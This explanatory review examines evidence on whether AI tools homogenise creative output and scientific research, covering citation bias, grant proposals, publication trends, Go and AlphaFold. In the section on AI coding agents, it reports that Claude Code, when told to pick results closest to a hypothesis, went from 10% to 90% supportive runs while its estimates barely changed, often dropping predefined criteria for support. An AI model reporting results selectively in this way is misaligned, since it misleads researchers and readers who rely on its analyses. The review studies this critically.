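The toy task is the most dramatic example, but other tasks showed the same pattern. Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments. The comparisons are not independent, since many apply different measures to the same ideas. One experiment showed no clear loss of variety, perhaps because its task left little room for variety even without AI.

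Participants also tended to send ChatGPT similar prompts, so some of the overlap came from how people used it. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Axios' *Study* (2025) found that GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but much less varied than people's. Later models may not have closed the gap, since Patel and colleagues found that models' answers became more alike between 2023 and 2026.

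### How general is the effect?

The toy experiment is not typical. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 19 studies that compared people working with AI and people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations, which De Rooij and Biskjaer call small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from AI-assisted work would show more similarity than one from unaided work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

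The effect also depends on the kind of task. Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker for open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. This is worrying for science, because research problems are usually closer to the transport example. But scientists also bring data and specialist knowledge that these participants didn't have.

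Other reviews suggest that the loss of variety depends on the tool and how people use it. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found that people working with AI produced less varied ideas in some settings. The effects on creativity differed between studies by far more than chance would explain, and only the choice of AI model consistently accounted for the differences.

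*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the ideas of people who used ChatGPT were less distinct than those of people who used a different creativity tool. So getting help doesn't by itself make people's ideas alike. The paper also describes a real crowdsourcing contest in which people working alone proposed more novel solutions, while AI-assisted solutions scored higher for feasibility and value. A company that needs one workable solution might prefer the AI-assisted ones.

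Some designs avoid at least part of the loss of variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that ideas from AI systems playing different characters can offset the narrowing that Doshi and Hauser found. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier experiments tested only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users. Those experiments show that AI can reduce variety, but they don't show how often it does so in ordinary use.

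### Does the effect last?

If people's ideas stay alike after they stop using AI, switching it off would not restore a group's variety. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested this with 61 university students. On the first day, everyone worked unaided. For the next five days, 31 of them used ChatGPT for creative tasks while the other 30 continued alone. Everyone worked unaided again on day 7, and once more 30 days after the experiment. The table shows how similar the answers were when students listed unusual uses for an object, with higher numbers meaning more similar answers:

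| Time of test | Students who never used ChatGPT | Students in the ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, everyone unaided | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7, everyone unaided | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 30-day follow-up, everyone unaided | 0.33 | 0.39 |

During the five days, the ChatGPT group's ideas were more creative but also more alike. Liu and colleagues report that after the group lost access, its ideas were about as creative as everyone else's but still more alike. They take this as a sign that ChatGPT had a lasting influence on how the students thought.

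The evidence for a lasting effect is weak. The gap between the groups grew from 0.03 on day 7 to 0.06 at the follow-up, but if a habit were fading, the gap should have shrunk. Liu and colleagues also measured how widely the answers spread on a two-dimensional map, and on day 7 the spreads for this task were nearly the same in both groups. With about 30 people in each group and a single object at the follow-up, a few students who happened to think alike could explain the difference.

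De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stay similar after they stop using AI, but only a few of the studies they pooled tested this, and they call the evidence preliminary.

### What the models suggest reading

Scientists also ask AI systems which papers to read. If the systems keep recommending the same famous papers, scientists may start from the same reading even when they think of their own ideas.

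Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o the title, abstract and publication details of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references for each from memory. The researchers could match about 43% of the 274,951 suggested references to real publications. Around 90% of these matched references were among the top 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the top-1% share in the papers' actual reference lists.

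A model is more likely to give a famous paper's details correctly, so counting only references that exist could skew the results towards famous papers. To check for this, Algaba and colleagues compared the model's real suggestions with an equal number of the most-cited references from each paper's own list. The model's suggestions still had more citations. They were also about as relevant to the paper as the scientists' own references, so a reader would have no obvious reason to distrust them.

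Newer models show a similar preference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that the real papers they suggested had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for papers in the same fields. This comparison exaggerates the bias because scientists also tend to cite well-known papers, so Algaba and colleagues' comparison with real reference lists is fairer.

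A search tool could find less famous papers, but the model still has to choose among the results. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, tested this choice with 120 papers about one machine-learning technique. They repeatedly showed 11 models a random 30 of the papers and asked for a short review or opinion piece citing at most ten. They kept the real titles and abstracts but replaced the authors' names, shuffled the dates and hid the citation counts.

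The models still tended to cite the same papers. The 12 most-cited papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% if the model had chosen at random. The choices of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were almost as similar to one another as those of models from the same company. Even the best mixture of models left 55% of the excess concentration, so using several assistants would only partly solve the problem.

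Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their choices were no more concentrated than random ones. One person completed 41 of their 53 assignments, so the result is weak evidence of how much experts agree with one another. It also doesn't prove that the experts chose better, since the models may have picked papers that really were more useful. But if thousands of scientists delegate this choice to the models, the same papers will keep getting attention whether or not they deserve it.

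### How far do these findings apply to scientists?

The broadest case for concern is an opinion piece by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, which reviews research on language, perspective and reasoning. They argue that models favour common patterns from their training data, that people absorb these patterns, and that some of the resulting text is used to train later models.

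The evidence is strongest for language. When people use a model to polish their writing, including academic abstracts, the texts become more alike and reveal less about their authors. But similar wording doesn't necessarily mean similar ideas, since two biologists could polish their papers with the same model and still disagree about the cause of a disease. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts in which language models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning.

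Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with a model that researchers had set up to favour or oppose it. The writers tended to adopt the model's position, and their own opinions had shifted when they were surveyed later. But a scientist who has spent ten years studying a protein is probably harder to sway about that protein than a member of the public is about social media.

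Sourati and colleagues base their argument about reasoning partly on short creativity experiments, including Doshi and Hauser's. They also cite Hong and Page for the claim that groups whose members reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able people. That claim is too strong, since later simulations found that either kind of group can perform better, depending on the problem. Sourati and colleagues say that nobody has done the long-term studies needed to show how relying on AI changes people's reasoning.

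Scientists should be better protected than most of these participants because they know their subject, work on a problem for months or years, and have colleagues who criticise their ideas. In Bao and colleagues' survey, senior scientists were less willing than others to pursue the AI's hypotheses. But the same person may have much less protection outside their speciality. A chemist who asks a chatbot for ideas about statistics, or a new doctoral student who asks for a thesis topic, is much closer to the people who designed toys from a brick and a fan.

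## Has research narrowed as scientists took up AI?

Scientists' papers and grant proposals are a better test of narrowing than experiments in which people invent toys from a brick and a fan. Several teams have searched millions of these documents for signs of narrowing, and their conclusions seem to conflict. This is partly because, as in research on the move to online journals, some studies compared users with non-users while others tracked whole fields. The studies also used "AI" to mean different things, such as a chatbot that helps with writing, a program that classifies images of tumours, or the subject of the research itself.

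### Papers that use AI cover less ground

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from the natural sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods as well as apply them. They trained a small language model on articles from AI journals and conferences, then had it classify every paper as using AI or not, based on the title and abstract. It identified 310,957 papers that used AI, and its classifications mostly agreed with experts' labels on a sample.

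Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. This may be partly because more ambitious or better-funded scientists take up AI first, but an advantage remained when the study compared people with similar early careers.

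To compare the range of the two groups of papers, they turned each title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. They then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from each discipline and calculated what they call knowledge extent, the distance from the centre of a batch to the paper farthest from it:

$$\text{KE} = \max_{i}\,\lVert p_i - c\rVert$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the embedding of paper *i*, and *c* is the average of all the embeddings in the batch. Larger batches tend to have a larger extent, so the two batches had to be the same size. Hao and colleagues repeated the draw 1,000 times. The median extent of the AI batches was 4.63% smaller than that of the other batches, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

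Knowledge extent can rank batches oddly because it depends on a single paper, the one farthest from the centre. For example, five papers at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 along a line have their centre at 4, and the farthest is 6 away. Five papers at 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10 have their centre at 5, and the farthest is only 5 away, although most people would call the second batch more spread out. One stray paper in the wrong discipline could set the score for a batch of 1,000. But Hao and colleagues also calculated an entropy score that takes account of every paper, and the AI papers scored lower on that too.

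A harder problem is that an embedding of an abstract mixes the paper's topic with its method. A paper on detecting skin cancer and a paper on predicting heart failure will share much of their vocabulary if both train a neural network. Some of the 4.63% may therefore come from AI papers sharing a method, even if their topics are as far apart as those of other papers.

### Lonely crowds

Hao and colleagues also looked at what happened after a paper came out. If *n* later papers cite it, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among them, and in each pair the later paper could cite the earlier one. Follow-on engagement is the share of these pairs in which it does:

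$$\text{EG} = \frac{2k}{n(n-1)}$$

where *k* is the number of citations among the later papers. If five papers cite the original, there are ten pairs, and three citations among them give an engagement of 30%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many researchers gather around one popular paper and pay little attention to one another.

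Low engagement could have a more harmless cause. A paper that introduces a useful tool attracts citations from people working on unrelated problems, who have no reason to cite each other. Another result from the same study fits this explanation: papers that cited a given AI paper covered a range 3.46% wider, on average, than those that cited a non-AI paper. A single AI paper therefore seems to lead to more varied work than a non-AI paper does, even though AI papers as a group cover a narrower range.

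Hao and colleagues worry that researchers who ignore one another may duplicate work. They sampled 590 million pairs of papers that cited the same earlier paper. Pairs that didn't cite each other were usually further apart in topic than pairs that did, but the closest non-citing pairs were 76.5% closer together than the closest citing pairs. The comparison of closest pairs is weak because the sample had about ten times as many non-citing pairs, and the closest pair in a larger collection will usually be closer by chance.

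Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the availability of data. AI methods need large datasets to learn from, so scientists apply them where such datasets already exist. The study found that the concentration of AI papers in an area was related to the amount of available data, but had almost no relationship to whether the area was already popular, highly cited or favoured by funders. A field with millions of labelled scans will attract AI projects, while questions about how a phenomenon began may get less attention because few records exist.

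### Why 4.63% is not the amount science has shrunk

According to the abstract of the *Nature* paper, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". This wording suggests a change in science as a whole, which the study did not measure.

AI papers made up only 0.75% of the papers in the study, so the chance that two papers picked at random both used AI is about one in 18,000. AI papers could therefore be very alike and still have almost no effect on the average distance between papers in natural science. This may change, because their share is growing quickly and has risen between 11-fold (in geology) and 52-fold (in biology) since 1980.

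Most of these papers also used older kinds of AI. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort items into classes, and convolutional neural networks, which recognise images. Large language models were among the 15 most common methods, but the generative AI period covers only about the last two of the 45 years. Hao and colleagues found a consistent pattern in that period but call the analysis preliminary. Their explanation may not apply to chatbots, since a scientist can ask one for a hypothesis about a rare disease without having a dataset.

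The most important limit is that the 4.63% figure compares two groups of papers, while showing that science has narrowed requires comparing science before and after AI. Papers that use any one instrument will probably cover less ground than a random sample of all the others. For example, papers that use electron microscopes don't include surveys of whale migration, but that doesn't mean microscopes narrowed biology. Topics disappear only if people stop working on them. To show that AI caused this, researchers would need to find out what AI users would otherwise have studied and whether anyone else took it up. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully identify cause and effect.

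### The same scientist, with more AI and with less

One fairer comparison is between different pieces of work by the same person. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, did this with applications to the two main American funders of basic research, the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). They obtained every proposal, funded or not, from two large universities with a start date between 2021 and 2025, about 4,100 to the NIH and 1,600 to the NSF. They also analysed the public abstracts of about 131,000 awards.

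They estimated AI use from wording. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite thousands of abstracts from 2021, before chatbots were common, and counted how often each word appeared in the human and rewritten sentences. Suppose "underscore" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of rewritten ones. If it appears in 3% of a new batch of sentences, the best estimate is that AI wrote or edited 20% of them, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. The real method combines many words, but an abstract has few sentences, so the estimate for any one proposal is rough. From 2023, abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and the other with estimates centred on 10% to 15%.

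Qian and colleagues then measured the average cosine distance between each abstract and everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the results within each year from 0 to 100. Awards with heavy AI use (the 75th percentile) ranked about 5 points lower for distinctiveness at the NSF than awards with light use (the 25th), and about 4 points lower at the NIH. The same pattern appeared in the confidential proposals. The analysis compared each investigator only with themselves, so lasting differences between conventional and adventurous scientists can't explain the pattern. It also controlled for the year, field and size of the grant.

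However, wording alone might have explained this result if chatbots make every abstract sound like a successful one. The researchers tested this by having AI rewrite existing abstracts without changing the science, according to the Northwestern Innovation Institute, where they work. The rewriting barely changed how closely the abstracts resembled successful ones. The heavier users of AI therefore seem to have proposed more conventional projects, not just described them in more conventional language.

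That still doesn't mean the AI suggested those projects. The same difference would appear if scientists wrote their daring proposals by hand and used a chatbot for routine ones. The result also doesn't show that either agency's funding became less varied overall, because percentile ranks within a year always average about 50, even if every proposal that year moved closer to the previous year's awards.

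### Who gets the money

Qian and colleagues found that the same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher at the NIH, but they found no significant relationship at the NSF. NIH awards with heavier AI use also led to about 5% more papers, but not to significantly more papers in the top 5% by citations. If NIH reviewers favour these proposals, they add to any narrowing that happened when scientists wrote them.

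Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) reports that the difference between the agencies remained when the researchers looked only at biomedical projects, so it doesn't simply reflect what each agency funds. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian suggests that NIH reviewers may prefer incremental projects that reliably produce papers, but says this is speculation. The two results may also be closer than they look, because a four-point difference at the NSF could easily have gone undetected. The NSF sample was less than half the size of the NIH one, and only scientists with more than one proposal can be compared with themselves.

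The agencies' rules differ as well. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) says that the NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work, though they may use AI for limited tasks. The NSF encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI but doesn't require it. Most of the proposals in the study probably predate the NIH's announcement, so the study can't show whether the rule had any effect.

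### More papers, and a wider range of reading

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, applied a similar word-based detector to 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science). The researchers counted authors as having adopted AI from their first paper whose abstract showed signs of it, and compared them with similar authors who had not adopted it.

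After adopting AI, authors posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions (43.0% to 89.3%) and smaller for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries (23.7% to 46.2%). Chatbots save more time for people writing in a second language, so this pattern supports the idea that AI caused some of the increase. But the figures may be too high. The detector is more likely to find AI wording when someone writes many papers, so the "adoption" date may often mark the start of a productive period that would have happened anyway.

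The additional papers were not necessarily good. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge from the prose how careful the work is will rely more on an author's reputation and university. This could make it harder for outsiders with new approaches to get attention, as in the crowded fields Chu and Evans studied.

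Kusumegi and colleagues found evidence against narrowing in what people read. Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, and they used 246 million visits to arXiv papers to compare how reading then changed among people arriving from Bing and from Google. After the chatbot appeared, Bing users opened books at a 26.3% higher rate, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and had fewer citations.

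Authors' reference lists changed in the same direction. After adopting AI, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, although the effect was not significant on SSRN. The works they cited were 0.38 years newer on average and had 2.34% less citation impact. This seems to contradict Algaba and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o suggested famous papers when it had to recall references from memory. But Bing's chatbot could search the web, and the researchers in Kusumegi's study chose their own citations. They may also have used AI mainly to polish their English.

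The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) reports that the team counted only references it could confirm as real, so the result isn't caused by chatbots inventing obscure papers. But it doesn't show how much variety the scientists gained. Newer papers have had less time to collect citations, so part of the fall in citation impact may be due to the fall in age. More importantly, these are averages for each author. If a thousand authors all replaced the same old classic with the same new preprint, their references would become newer and less cited, but no more varied.

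### Fields before and after ChatGPT

Only a comparison over time can show whether a field has become less varied. The largest such comparison to use full texts, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The computer science, mathematics and physics papers come from arXiv, and the health and life sciences papers come from the biomedical archive PubMed Central.

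Bekkerman and colleagues listed the technical terms in each paper and worked out the share of the total that each term made up. To compare two papers with shares *P* and *Q*, they used the Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$d = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t P_t\log_2\frac{P_t}{M_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t Q_t\log_2\frac{Q_t}{M_t}}$$

where *M* is the average of the two papers' shares. The distance is 0 for papers with identical shares and 1 for papers with no terms in common. Suppose one paper's terms are half "mite" and half "virus", and another's are half "virus" and half "pesticide". In the average, "virus" has 50% and the others 25% each. Both sums come to 0.5, so the distance is √0.5, or about 0.71. For each field and year, Bekkerman and colleagues averaged the distance over 100,000 random pairs.

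The average hardly changed in mathematics or physics. In computer science it fell by 0.016 over the decade, but it was already falling in 2015, and the decline slowed after 2022, from about 0.0019 a year to 0.0011.

Measured diversity fell in biology and medicine, and fell faster after 2022, which seemed to confirm what critics of AI had feared. But much of the growing similarity came from standard text that journals increasingly require, such as copyright licences, ethics statements and lists of who did what. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of the decline disappeared. Their filter may have removed a little too much, since the list also includes "statistical analysis", "study design" and "experimental design". If biomedical papers were settling on the same methods, deleting these phrases would hide some of the evidence.

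A small decline remained in health sciences. One statistical test favoured a faster decline after 2022 by about seven to one, but this evidence disappeared without the 2025 figure. The result for life sciences was inconclusive. Bekkerman and colleagues say that, with only three yearly figures after 2022, they can put an upper limit on the size of any extra decline but can't rule one out.

Their measure could also miss serious narrowing. Two random papers from the same broad field share so few terms that the average distance is around 0.98. If 1% of life science papers were about honeybees, only one random pair in 10,000 would consist of two honeybee papers, so the average would barely move even if every honeybee researcher switched to the same hypothesis. The evidence against a large, general loss of topics since 2022 is therefore good, but we can infer little from it about whether the people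 working on each topic still try different approaches.

### Scientists moving between fields

Individual scientists have, if anything, broadened their work. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, traced the publications of 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine. On average, these scientists published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, 15.6% above the level expected from the earlier trend. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5% over the same period.

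A field could still narrow if all its members branched out in the same direction, such as into machine learning. Zheng and colleagues checked for this and found that papers in the major fields became more evenly spread over about 3,000 topics after 2022, and that scientists who left their main field moved into a wider mix of other fields. The increase in breadth remained after the researchers accounted for how many papers each person published.

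It is harder to say how much AI contributed to this. Scientists whose papers had the most AI-like wording already worked across more fields than others before 2023, and the gap then widened. Zheng and colleagues call this a mixture of selection and reinforcement and don't claim that AI caused the change. The pandemic could also have contributed, because many biomedical researchers worked on COVID-19 in the years just before 2023, and some of the later spread may come from their return to other subjects. The growth in breadth was also especially strong among authors in China, where databases have more trouble telling apart people with the same name. When a database merges two people's records, it can appear that one scientist works across more fields.

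These results are in tension with the trend that Bao and colleagues reported across 39 million papers, in which medical papers spread out briefly and then drew closer to the centre of the field. Bao and colleagues measured distances between embeddings, while Zheng and colleagues counted papers in fixed topics.

### Crowding into AI itself

Computer science is the one field where both Bekkerman's team and others found clear narrowing. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, took the ten most characteristic keywords from the abstracts of 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unevenly attention was spread across keywords using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword receives the same attention and approaches 1 if a few receive nearly all of it. The coefficient stayed flat for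 almost three decades, through the arrival of the web and the smartphone, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025.

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. AI's share of computer-science papers then grew from 40% to more than 55%. Lu and colleagues also counted 918,862 changes of subfield by authors between 1990 and 2025, of which 53.8% were into AI. Moves out of AI can make up at most the other 46.2%, so at least about 70,000 more moves were into AI than out of it. Most of the newcomers were mid-career and fairly well established, so the other subfields were losing people who might have led them.

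Lu and colleagues also tried to count ideas, treating a noun as a new idea when it first appeared in at least ten papers in two successive years. New ideas became more common after the image-recognition program AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer, but each time the rate then dropped. The stock of ideas in use fell below its expected ceiling after each breakthrough, more steeply the second time. They see early signs of another fall since large language models arrived, but say they need more years of data to be sure. Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, because this method counts the name of every new model as an idea but misses new arguments made in familiar words.

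Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle outside AI research, in structural biology, after cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, and again after AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes. Scientists flock to methods that work, and for a while this may be the best use of their time. In Kitcher's model, a field should move people towards an approach whose chances of success have improved. The danger is that too few will keep working on the alternatives that might produce the next breakthrough, though Lu and colleagues can't yet show that this has happened.

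Peer review may make this narrowing worse. Across 73,089 reviews for computer-science venues, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Several big conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of them very prolific, and found that those five dominated the reviewing and the accepted papers clustered around their preferences. The result depends on assuming that reviewers prefer work like their own, and Lu and colleagues present it as an illustration rather than a forecast.

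### Which claims about cause survive?

| Study | What it compared | Kind of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | AI papers with other papers | Mostly older machine learning | Knowledge extent 4.63% smaller for AI papers |
| Qian and colleagues | The same investigator's proposals and awards | Language models used in writing | Heavier use ranked 4 to 5 percentile points closer to recent awards |
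| Kusumegi and colleagues | Authors before and after adoption, with non-adopters | Language models used in writing | More papers, with newer and less-cited references |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | Five fields, year by year | Language models, from the timing alone | Little change in topic variety after 2022 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Scientists' records, year by year | Mainly timing, plus signs of AI writing | More fields per scientist after 2022 |
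| Lu and colleagues | Computer science, year by year | AI as a subject of research | Attention more unequal since 2017 |

None of these studies assigned AI to scientists at random, so all their claims about cause depend on ruling out other explanations. The claim that language models help scientists write more papers has the strongest support. Adopters' output rose relative to that of similar authors, and it rose most for those who had the most to gain from help with English. The size of the increase is less certain.

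It is plausible but unproven that using a language model makes a scientist's proposals more conventional. Qian and colleagues ruled out lasting differences between people as the explanation, and used the rewriting test to rule out an effect of wording alone. They could not rule out that scientists save the chatbot for their safer projects. A funder could settle this by giving an AI assistant to randomly chosen applicants and comparing their proposals with everyone else's.

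The evidence does not show that AI has already narrowed science as a whole. Hao and colleagues' figure describes a small group of papers, and the studies that follow broad fields over time find either no clear change since 2022 or changes with other possible causes. But a small effect like the one Qian and colleagues found could exist without showing up in those averages. A shift of five percentile points among only some authors would hardly change the distance between two random papers, particularly within three years.

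Attention in computer science has narrowed, most likely because AI has succeeded as a research subject. Chatbots can't have started the narrowing, which began at least five years before ChatGPT came out.

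## When does AI widen the search?

AI can also make research more varied. When software does most of the work, approaches that used to take too long or cost too much may become practical, and scientists may try things they would have avoided. Researchers have found some evidence of this in data analysis, protein science, mathematics and the board game Go.

### Forty AI analyses of one question

In an earlier project, 73 teams of researchers used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave this task to two AI agents that write and run code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times, with no memory of its earlier runs. The table compares them with 20 of the human teams, picked at random:

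| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the analysis per team or run | 16 | 18 | 53 |
| Typical similarity between two versions | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Included Eastern European countries | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Used only the 13 countries of an older study | 25% | 30% | 50% |

To score similarity, Alizadeh and colleagues listed 174 choices an analyst could make, such as which countries to include. The score for two versions was the number of choices they shared divided by the number that at least one of them made. Two versions that shared three choices and each made one other would score 3/5, or 0.6.

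They conclude that Codex matched the variety of the human teams and Claude Code exceeded it. Codex did match the human teams in the number of versions, but its versions were much more alike than theirs. The case for Claude Code is stronger, because its versions were about as varied as the humans' and it ran three times as many. It also planned checks that no human team's plan mentioned, such as repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn.

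Even so, both agents chose from a narrower range of countries than the human teams did. Claude Code's main analysis also usually included both the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving, which none of the 342 human versions did. If many social scientists used Claude Code, each might get a wide range of checks built around the same main analysis.

The agents' conclusions were less reliable than their calculations. In another set of runs, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to try several defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Many of its plans no longer stated in advance what would count as support, and runs without such a rule nearly always reported support. For Codex, the share rose only from three in 20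 to five in 20.

The human teams never received such an instruction, so we can't tell whether people would have resisted it better. But the result shows a danger in having many analyses to choose from. Running 50 versions and reporting them all gives readers a better idea of how uncertain the answer is, but a researcher can now also mislead them more easily by reporting only the most convenient version.

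### Go after AlphaGo

In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and professionals soon began to study with similar programs. There are detailed records of Go games from long before and after the match, so researchers can see how players' choices changed.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs arrived, players made better decisions and more often played moves not seen in earlier games. These novel moves also came earlier in the game and were better than novel moves had been before.

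Players' openings were also becoming more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the standard sequences for opening play in a corner of the board, using nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. The four most popular sequences made up 8% to 13% of play until 2017, when the first strong program became publicly available. Their share then rose to as much as 37%. The sum of the squared shares of all sequences rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular sequences to 20.

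Both results can be true because novelty is measured against past play, while variety depends on how much players differ from one another. The most popular sequence of the AI period had almost never appeared before 2017, and it soon made up 18.7% of play. The first players to use it were doing something new, but the hundreds who followed made the game less varied. The best players converged most, perhaps because they understood the programs' suggestions well enough to use them.

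AI's effect on go looks smaller over a longer history. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines the first two moves of more than 118,000 games played since 1600. Their variety peaked in the early 1980s, reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and rose moderately when superhuman programs arrived. Openings changed unusually fast around 2018, but the pace soon returned to normal. A map of the first 50 moves of each game shows no new clusters of openings in the AI period.

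Beheim's results don't rule out the convergence that Choi and colleagues found, since players could vary their first two moves more while playing the same few sequences in the corners. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) cautions against blaming AI for a decline that began earlier, when players' many small groups were merging into a few large ones. That caution applies to the first two moves, but the merging is a weaker explanation for the corner sequences, whose concentration stayed low for about 14 years and then jumped when the programs became available.

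*Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports a similar pattern in chess. The more that players on one platform had used AI to analyse their games, the less varied their openings were as a group.

Some of the convergence in Go was probably progress. The new corner sequences are more balanced between the two players, so players had good reason to switch. They also spent less time on these sequences and more on the later, less predictable part of the game. But a Go program can estimate the chance of winning after every move, and most sciences have no comparable way to check whether the approach everyone has adopted is the best one.

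### Did AlphaFold send biologists to unfamiliar proteins?

Determining a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In 2021 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2, which predicts these shapes by computer. The company has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Three studies from 2026 tested whether AlphaFold2 drew biologists towards proteins that few people had studied.

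In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) examined 245,396 experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where laboratories deposit them. They counted a structure as novel if the archive had no earlier structure of a closely similar protein. Before AlphaFold2, the novel share of each project's structures was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 percentage points above the earlier trend. The change came mainly from papers that cited AlphaFold and from proteins whose shapes it predicted with high confidence.

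Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared research on proteins that had no experimental structure before AlphaFold with research on proteins that did. Basic research on the proteins previously without a structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to the others, but they found no similar rise in early-stage drug research after three years. Sun and colleagues found that research on little-studied human genes also increased and, measured relative to 2020, was about 29% above the level projected from its earlier trend.

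Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reached a less hopeful conclusion about laboratories that determine protein structures. They compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each AlphaFold2 had predicted well. For proteins it had predicted well in full, the number of follow-up structures of proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. The number of first structures of unsolved proteins didn't rise, and most of those that laboratories produced were of proteins similar to known ones. Structures from new protein families became less common, as did structures with new kinds of fold.

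The two studies of the archive disagree partly because they use different baselines. Sun and colleagues count it as a gain if novelty stops falling, while Mohnen and Gans ask whether first structures increased for well-predicted proteins relative to others. The second method better excludes the effects of field-wide events, such as laboratories reopening after the pandemic, but it misses any benefit that AlphaFold2 brought to all proteins equally. The baselines can't explain the whole disagreement, since one study finds that novelty held up best among well-predicted proteins and the other finds fewer structures from new families.

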